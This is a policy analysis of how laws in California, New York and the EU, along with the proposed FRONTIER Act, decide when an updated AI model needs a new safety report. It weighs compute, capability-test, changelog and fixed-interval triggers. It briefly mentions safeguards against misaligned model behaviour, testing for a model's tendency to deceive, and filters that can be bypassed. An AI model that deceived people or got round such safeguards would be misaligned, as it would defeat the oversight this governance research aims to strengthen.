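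The same general law might matter for large developers too, because section 22757.15 authorizes a penalty but not an order to publish the missing report. SB 53 also gives the Attorney General no special power to demand test results, so the office would have to use its ordinary investigative powers, such as subpoenas, and would need staff who can interpret what it receives. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

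No California agency can settle in advance whether an update is minor. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year. The department must consider, among other things, whether people outside the company could verify that a definition applies. "Substantially modified" isn't one of the terms it must review, though it would benefit from the same scrutiny. The department could presumably mention the phrase anyway, but only the legislature could change the law.

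### New York can write a rule

New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, allows the state's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) to adopt rules "as needed" to implement the act. DIGIT may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would support safety and transparency.

These powers are probably broad enough for DIGIT to define "substantially modified". A developer might object that the act already requires large developers to explain how they decide whether a model has been substantially modified, so a DIGIT definition would contradict the act. DIGIT could answer that the phrase also applies to smaller developers, which have no framework, so someone must be able to define it for them. A rule that set a minimum and let large developers adopt stricter criteria would be easier to defend than one that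 replaced their criteria altogether.

The law firm Davis Polk notes that DIGIT's rules are subject to notice and comment, so the office must publish a proposal and consider public comments before adopting it. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide from late November 2026, describes a registration portal and guidance on quarterly filings but no draft rules. No draft definition of "substantially modified" appears to be public. Developers will therefore start with their own criteria when the act takes effect on 1 January.

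DIGIT can't fine the chat company for failing to publish a transparency report on version 4.1. As in California, the state's Attorney General would have to sue, and the possible claims and good-faith protection are nearly the same as California's. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each subsequent one. If the company wrongly omitted reports on versions 4.1, 4.2 and 4.3, it could owe up to $7 million in New York, compared with $3 million in California. The company could argue that a violation is "subsequent" only if a court has already found an earlier one, which would reduce the New York maximum to $3 million. As in California, these penalties apply only to large developers, and private parties can't sue under the act.

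Large developers must file a disclosure statement about their ownership and contacts. If they don't file it, or don't correct false information in it, DIGIT itself can impose a smaller penalty, a fine of $1,000 a day, after a hearing. DIGIT decides what else the statement must contain, so it could perhaps require a current list of models and versions, and officials would then at least know that version 4.1 exists.

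On 17 November 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit that will lead her office's work on the RAISE Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The unit is still hiring lawyers. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes a bill that would strengthen the act's penalties by applying the maximum for each day of a violation, so a repeat violation that lasted 30 days could cost $90 million. The bill would also require annual outside audits and make a senior officer certify the company's filings. That certification could matter in a dispute over an update, because the officer would have a reason to ask whether the engineers' judgment was sound.

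### What the AI Office can do

In the EU, the AI Office already has the company's Model Report on version 4, so it can begin by asking why the company didn't update it. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission, acting through the AI Office, require a provider to supply documents and information. The company would have to hand over its hacking scores and explain why a 6-point gain didn't require an updated report. The Commission could fine the company solely for supplying incorrect or misleading information.

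If the answers aren't enough to assess whether the company has complied, the AI Office can evaluate version 4.1 itself under Article 92. It can also evaluate the model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests and can require access to the model, including its source code. Neither state law gives officials a similar power.

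Article 93 lets the Commission require a company to reduce a model's risks if the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern". Where necessary, the Commission can also restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have the company withdraw or recall it. Recalling version 4.1 over missing paperwork would be disproportionate, and the company would surely contest it. Restrictions would be much more plausible if the evaluation found that version 4.1 completes 70% of the hacking tasks and that its filters are easy to bypass. The Commission can also accept commitments from the company and make them binding, which might be the most likely way for a dispute about a report to end.

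Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. A careless company can be fined for an honest mistake, but one that tested version 4.1 thoroughly and made a defensible judgment might avoid a fine even if the AI Office disagreed. The company has a right to be heard before the Commission decides. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

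Signing the Code gives the AI Office more evidence to use against a company in such a dispute, but the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. That should help a company that made a reasonable effort to follow the Code more than one that signed it and ignored it.

| | California | New York, from 2027 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can challenge the company's judgment | The Attorney General | The Attorney General | The AI Office |
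| Who decides whether it broke the law | A court | A court | The Commission, subject to review by the Court of Justice |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Penalties for smaller developers | None under SB 53 | None under the RAISE Act for a missing report | The same maximum |
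| Protection for honest mistakes | Reasonable good-faith statements | The same | No fine without intent or negligence |

### How would anyone find out?

All of these powers depend on somebody noticing that version 4.1 has changed more than the company admits, and the engineer on the safety team is well placed to notice. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the act. The engineer can tell the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone with authority inside the company that the safety report is missing, and a contract can't forbid this.

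If the company dismisses the engineer, the engineer must show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway. A large developer must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who uses it monthly updates, and normally share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter.

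This protection probably wouldn't cover a product engineer who happened to see the hacking scores, although California's general whistleblower law might. SB 53 also doesn't list journalists or researchers among the people to whom an employee may make a protected disclosure. From 2027 the Attorney General will publish a yearly summary of employees' reports, but it will be anonymized, so readers won't learn which company a report was about.

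The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, as Davis Polk points out, so employees in New York would depend on general employment law. The state Attorney General's office still urged workers in September 2026 to report dangerous and potentially illegal activity at AI companies, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. Companies that build products on version 4.1 can also submit a reasoned complaint to the AI Office.

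Outside researchers could test version 4.1 themselves but may struggle to prove that it has changed. They need results from version 4, which the company may have withdrawn, and the company's filters may block the hacking tasks. They would also have to run about 960 independent tasks on each version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 30% to 36%. Even a clear result wouldn't settle whether the improvement was substantial.

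A public body may be better able to do this work. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, New York has opened a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, that will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. But the RAISE Act doesn't require developers to give the centre special access. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California, too, needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

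The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 may be more thorough. An auditor with access to the company's records could list every version released that year, read the test results and ask why some versions had no report. This would catch an update that no employee complained about and no researcher tested. But the audit might happen many months after the release, and if the company's framework is vague, the auditor may be able to conclude only that the company's judgment was consistent with it.

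### Disputes so far

No public complaint, inquiry or enforcement action so far appears to have been mainly about whether an update needed a report. The best-known allegation under SB 53 concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's own framework required extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour because OpenAI had rated the model's cyber risk as "high". OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently over long periods, which OpenAI believed it could not do.

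OpenAI had published a safety report for the model, so the dispute was about whether it had followed its framework. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its meaning in the safety report. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and had relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgment. The chat company could defend its decision on version 4.1 in much the same way, by explaining after the fact what "material" meant in its framework and citing its engineers' opinion that the change was not material.

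California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex, so the state could be examining this or another case without the public knowing.

The Midas Project's question about Google's Deep Think update is a closer case because it concerned a change to an existing model. But it was about whether Google's own policy required new evaluations, not whether the law required it to publish a report. In Europe, the AI Office's requests for information in August and the Commission's later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents could lead officials to examine how companies handled particular updates, but neither is known to concern a missing update to a Model Report.

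## How could the trigger be defined more precisely?

A law could require a new report after a set amount of added compute, a measured gain in capability, a listed kind of change or a fixed period. It could also require a short public changelog entry for every update and a full report only for large ones. The changelog looks the most promising, because outsiders would at least learn of every update. But the law would still need one of the other triggers to determine which updates are large.

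| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added compute | Large training runs | Small runs with large effects, new tools, weaker filters | Keeping a running total | Gain capability through longer reasoning instead of training |
| Measured capability | Gains on the chosen tests, whatever caused them | Abilities nobody tested | Testing every update | Choose easy tests or run too few trials |
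| List of changes | The changes that legislators thought of | Everything else | Reports on harmless changes that happen to be on the list | Design or describe an update so that it falls outside the list |
| Fixed interval | Small changes that add up | Anything released since the last report | Reports on models that have barely changed | Release a major update just after a report |
| Changelog, with full reports for large updates | Every update, at least briefly | The importance of an update, if its entry is vague | A short entry each time | Write "general improvements" |

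### Added compute

California's vetoed SB 1047 and Anthropic's former policy both used compute as a trigger. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that METR doesn't necessarily endorse as ideal, uses compute only to prompt light tests. The developer runs these tests at points such as each doubling of effective compute, the end of each post-training phase, and just before the model gets new tools. The developer does a full risk assessment if the model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances change materially.

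Compute does well as a trigger by the standards California applies to its own definitions. When the California Department of Technology reviews who the law covers, it must aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply early, and that outsiders can verify, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

The main objection to a trigger based on training compute is that compute is a poor guide to risk, since the same amount can train a model on hacking exercises or on poetry. A company could also avoid the trigger by splitting one long training run into several short ones, but legislators can prevent this by counting all the compute used since the last report. A harder problem is that a company can let the model reason for longer without changing its weights, which may make it better at hacking but adds no training compute.

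Any numerical limit will also seem arbitrary near the cutoff. The legal research institute LawAI accepted this in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), its comments on a draft policy report for California. It compared thresholds with speed limits, where 65 miles per hour is hardly more principled than 66, but still considered thresholds useful and necessary.

### Measured capability

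A trigger based on a model's capabilities best fits the purpose of a safety report. It would cover a short fine-tuning run or a new scaffold that made a model much better at hacking, provided the company tested the model in the form customers use. Google's voluntary policy and Illinois's unenacted SB 3444 both contain versions of this trigger.

However, the company has to test every update before it knows whether it owes a report, so it does most of the work even for updates that turn out to be minor. The test results may also be too noisy to show whether a report is required.

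Suppose the chat company treats a gain of 10 percentage points on a hacking test as substantial, and runs the test 50 times on each version. Version 4 succeeds 15 times, a rate of 30%. The standard error of a success rate *p* over *n* independent runs is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.3 × 0.7/50), or about 6.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so version 4's true success rate could plausibly be from 17% to 43%.

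Comparing two versions adds more noise because both scores are uncertain. The standard error of the difference is about 9.2 points, nearly as large as the 10-point threshold. If version 4.1 were exactly as capable as version 4, it would still score at least 10 points higher about one time in six. If it were 15 points better, its measured gain would be under 10 points about a quarter of the time.

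Using more tests doesn't necessarily help. If the company ran ten independent tests like this one and published a report whenever any of them showed a 10-point gain, more than 80% of updates that changed nothing would trigger a report. Running each test more times does help, but the company would need about 360 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 40%. At 100 million tokens per run, as in some of the AI Security Institute's tests, that would take 36 billion tokens for each version.

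Who bears the burden of proof may matter more than the threshold. If a company owes a report only when its tests show a statistically significant gain, it benefits from running few tests. Legislators could instead require a report unless the company can show that the gain is below 10 points, which would give it a reason to test thoroughly. If both versions scored the same over 50 runs each, the company could rule out only gains above about 15 points, so it would have to publish. To rule out a 10-point gain, it would need about 115 runs of each version, again with identical scores.

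A company can still choose a test that suits it. For example, if version 4 already scores 95% on the chosen test, no later version can gain 10 points. The company might also test with a weak scaffold or a small token budget, which would hide improvements that customers later discover. A capability trigger therefore needs rules about which tests count and how the company must run them, and somebody has to keep those rules current.

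### A list of changes

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan federal bill, uses a list of examples to define the trigger. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed it still in a House committee in September. Like the state laws, the bill would require a transparency report when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model.

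Unlike the state laws, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines "substantial modification" as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The bill gives three examples: enabling a new fine-tuning capability, releasing the weights and adding a new feature. Under this definition, a change can be substantial even if the weights stay the same. It is uncertain whether the same is true under SB 53.

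But the definition handles retraining badly. Version 4.1 has new weights, but the chat company offers it through the same app with the same features. The company could argue that it hasn't changed how it deploys the model and so doesn't need a new report. It could add that the bill's section on emergency orders explicitly covers models produced by modifying the weights, so the drafters would have mentioned retraining in this definition too if they had meant to include it.

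The bill's compute clause counts "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification". The word "other" implies that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are substantial modifications, so even trivial fine-tuning might qualify as substantial. The definition is also somewhat circular, because a company has to decide whether a change makes a risk assessment necessary before it can tell whether the change is substantial.

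The bill leaves the details to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to issue criteria for substantial modifications. That deadline seems optimistic. According to LawAI, several federal agencies estimate that issuing a rule takes from six months to more than four years. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) cites a discouraging precedent in a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, under which officials still hadn't settled the definition of a reportable incident four years later.

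The new office may also lack the means to do the work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the Under Secretary's position in a single line and authorizes no funding. An earlier draft would have authorized $100 million a year for three years for the agency then responsible. Congress could still add money, but without it the criteria could well be late or vague.

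Congress could also tie the definition to an outside standard. LawAI describes a consumer safety law that adopted an industry body's toy standards and required the regulator to incorporate later revisions. A similar standard for AI updates could change faster than a statute, but someone would first have to write it.

### Fixed intervals

The Code's six-monthly update is the main working example of a fixed interval. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed outside organizations would assess the largest developers at least every six months, and more often if the assessors thought the risks required it. This part of the bill covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over the previous three years.

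If reports are due at fixed intervals, nobody has to decide whether an update is new, substantial or minor. That avoids one problem with rules for individual models, an approach the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks faces serious objections. Outsiders can also easily see whether a report is late.

The weakness of a fixed reporting schedule is delay. If updates arrive evenly through the year and the company reports every six months, the average time between an update and the next report is three months. A company could release a much more capable version the day after a report and not describe its risks for nearly half a year. If the company withdrew that version before the next report, it might never have to describe those risks, unless the report had to cover every version released since the last one.

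The U.S. House of Representatives text reduces this delay by combining the interval with a trigger based on risk. If an assessor concludes that a material change to a model invalidates its earlier finding that the risks were acceptable, it must send the government and the developer a supplemental report within seven days. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment after a substantial modification. Someone outside the company would judge whether the old findings still hold, but only if the assessor learned of the change in time.

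Different parts of a company's safety work may also need different intervals. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues for varying the frequency of internal audits because both the technology and the companies change quickly. The same reasoning could apply to reports. For example, a company might review its hacking tests every month and its procedures for protecting model weights once a year.

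### A changelog for every update

Under this design, the chat company would publish an entry for version 4.1 on the day of release. In it, the company could state that further reinforcement learning had produced new weights, that the filters were unchanged, and that the hacking score had risen from 30% to 36% since the last full report. The company would also give the number of test runs and explain why it thought no new report was needed.

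The state laws don't require a company to announce that it considers an update minor. Requiring a dated announcement with the company's reasons would fill this large gap. Researchers would know which versions to test again, an attorney general would have a record of the company's reasons, and readers could add up the gains from several small updates.

The existing rules and proposals only partly provide for a public changelog. The Code requires a changelog inside the Model Report, which the public normally doesn't see. The FRONTIER Act would require a transparency report to describe substantial modifications, but not minor updates. New York's new state office might be able to require a public changelog, but in California the legislature would probably have to pass a law.

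A changelog would need its own rules because a company could otherwise write "performance and safety improvements" every time. The rules could require a standard form on which the company states whether it changed the weights, tools, token limits, default instructions or safeguards, and which tests it ran. The company would sometimes need to keep details private, since announcing that it had loosened a particular filter could help attackers. It could send the full entry to the state and publish a shorter one.

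The state would also have to exclude trivial changes. Companies may adjust a system prompt many times a month and try several variants on different users at once. Excluding spelling corrections and similar edits requires another judgment about what matters, but a mistake would do much less harm because the company would omit a few lines instead of a full report.

Companies could also make their frameworks more precise without a statutory definition. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues consider the level of detail in frameworks one of California's important early choices. ARI (2026) proposes that the federal government set minimum standards for developers' frameworks and have independent bodies verify compliance. A minimum standard for updates could require each company to name its baseline, its tests and the size of gain that triggers a new report. Companies could still set different thresholds,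 but an auditor could tell whether each company had followed its own.

### Changes to AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already regulates AI products that change after release. For many devices, federal regulations require a new submission to the FDA when a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". The manufacturer first decides whether a change meets this standard and documents the decision. Under the FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes, the manufacturer compares the changed device with the one the FDA most recently cleared, so a series of small changes can eventually require a submission.

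Since Congress amended the law in 2022, manufacturers have also been able to ask the FDA to approve future changes in advance. To do this, a manufacturer submits what the FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI-enabled software calls a predetermined change control plan. The plan has three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

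Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes in brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new brands of scanner, as long as the software still detects at least 90% of strokes in a fixed test set. The plan wouldn't permit the release of a retrained version that detected only 87%. Teaching the software to find tumours would also fall outside the plan, because it would change what the software is for.

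An AI developer could publish a similar plan in its framework. The chat company might announce that it will retrain version 4 every month to make it better at programming. It would publish only a changelog entry if the hacking score stays below 40% and the filters still block 95% of a set of harmful requests. Because the company would have published these criteria before seeing the results, it would find it harder to call an awkward result immaterial.

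The comparison fails in two ways. First, a stroke detector has one intended use, and doctors can check its answers against patients' diagnoses. A general-purpose model has more uses than any test set can cover, and the most dangerous are ones its developer never intended. For catastrophic misuse, there are also few real cases to check the tests against. Second, the FDA reviews each plan before the manufacturer can rely on it, whereas no official would approve the chat company's plan under SB 53, so the company could set limits that it expected to meet.

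### Major and minor changes to aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration's Part 21 regulations divide changes to an aircraft's approved design into minor and major. A minor change has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. A manufacturer can have a minor change approved by a method the agency accepts, without first sending the agency supporting data. For a major change, the manufacturer must provide the data and show that the aircraft still meets the applicable requirements. If a change is so extensive that the agency would have to investigate almost the whole design again, the manufacturer needs a new design approval, called a type certificate.

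These rules set no numerical threshold for an "appreciable" effect, so even a field as mature as aviation relies on judgment. But they treat an aircraft change as major unless it qualifies as minor, whereas SB 53 requires a report only if a change is substantial. An AI law modelled on aviation could list characteristics such as hacking ability, knowledge of biological weapons, tendency to deceive and resistance to misuse, and require a report unless an update had no appreciable effect on any of them. A company that ran too few tests would then have to report if its results were too noisy to rule out such an effect, as it would if it had to rule out a 10-point gain.

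Aircraft engineers can usually calculate how a heavier seat affects balance, and they know it won't alter the engines. AI developers can't isolate the effects of a change as easily, because training a model on one task can change its behaviour on others, as the experiment with insecure code showed. If a developer had to rule out an effect on every listed characteristic, almost every retrained version might count as major.

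### How often should developers report?

Critics worry that frequent reports would become formulaic. A company that sells five models and updates each one every two weeks would publish 130 reports a year if every update needed one. Its staff would probably copy most of the text from the previous report, and few outsiders would read them all. As with reports on internal models, writing the reports would also compete with safety testing for staff time.

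The case for frequent reports is that companies replace models quickly, and even a careful report is of limited use once nobody can use the model it describes. If a company replaces its model every two months but reports twice a year, most of its customers will be using a version that the latest report doesn't describe. The public might then judge that version's hacking ability by its predecessor's score.

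SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so there is little evidence about which problem is worse in practice. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, supports mandatory transparency partly because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. That objection to prescriptive rules has little force against a changelog, which would record changes without limiting what developers may change.

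Much of the disagreement concerns full reports, and short entries could meet part of the need for current information. A sensible rule would require a short entry for every update that isn't trivial, and a full report when the combined changes since the last full report are large. It would also require a full report at least every six months for the most capable models that are still changing. The exact interval is debatable, but writing two reports a year on its leading model is unlikely to halt a company's safety work.

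Urgent safety fixes need a separate rule. Suppose the chat company discovers that a simple trick makes version 4 help with cyberattacks, and its engineers can fix this in two days by fine-tuning the model. If the fix counts as a substantial modification, SB 53 requires the company to publish a report by the time it releases the fix, and waiting for new tests would delay the fix. Legislators could let the company release the fix immediately with a changelog entry and publish any necessary report within, say, 20 days.

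Companies might label other updates as safety fixes. The FDA's 2017 guidance offers a useful limit. It generally excuses a software change from a new submission if the manufacturer made it *solely* to strengthen cybersecurity and it has no other impact on the device. An AI developer could rarely promise that fine-tuning had no other effect, but it could show that it had made no other deliberate change. If the chat company added a week of training on programming exercises to its weekend fix, it would have to meet the normal deadline.
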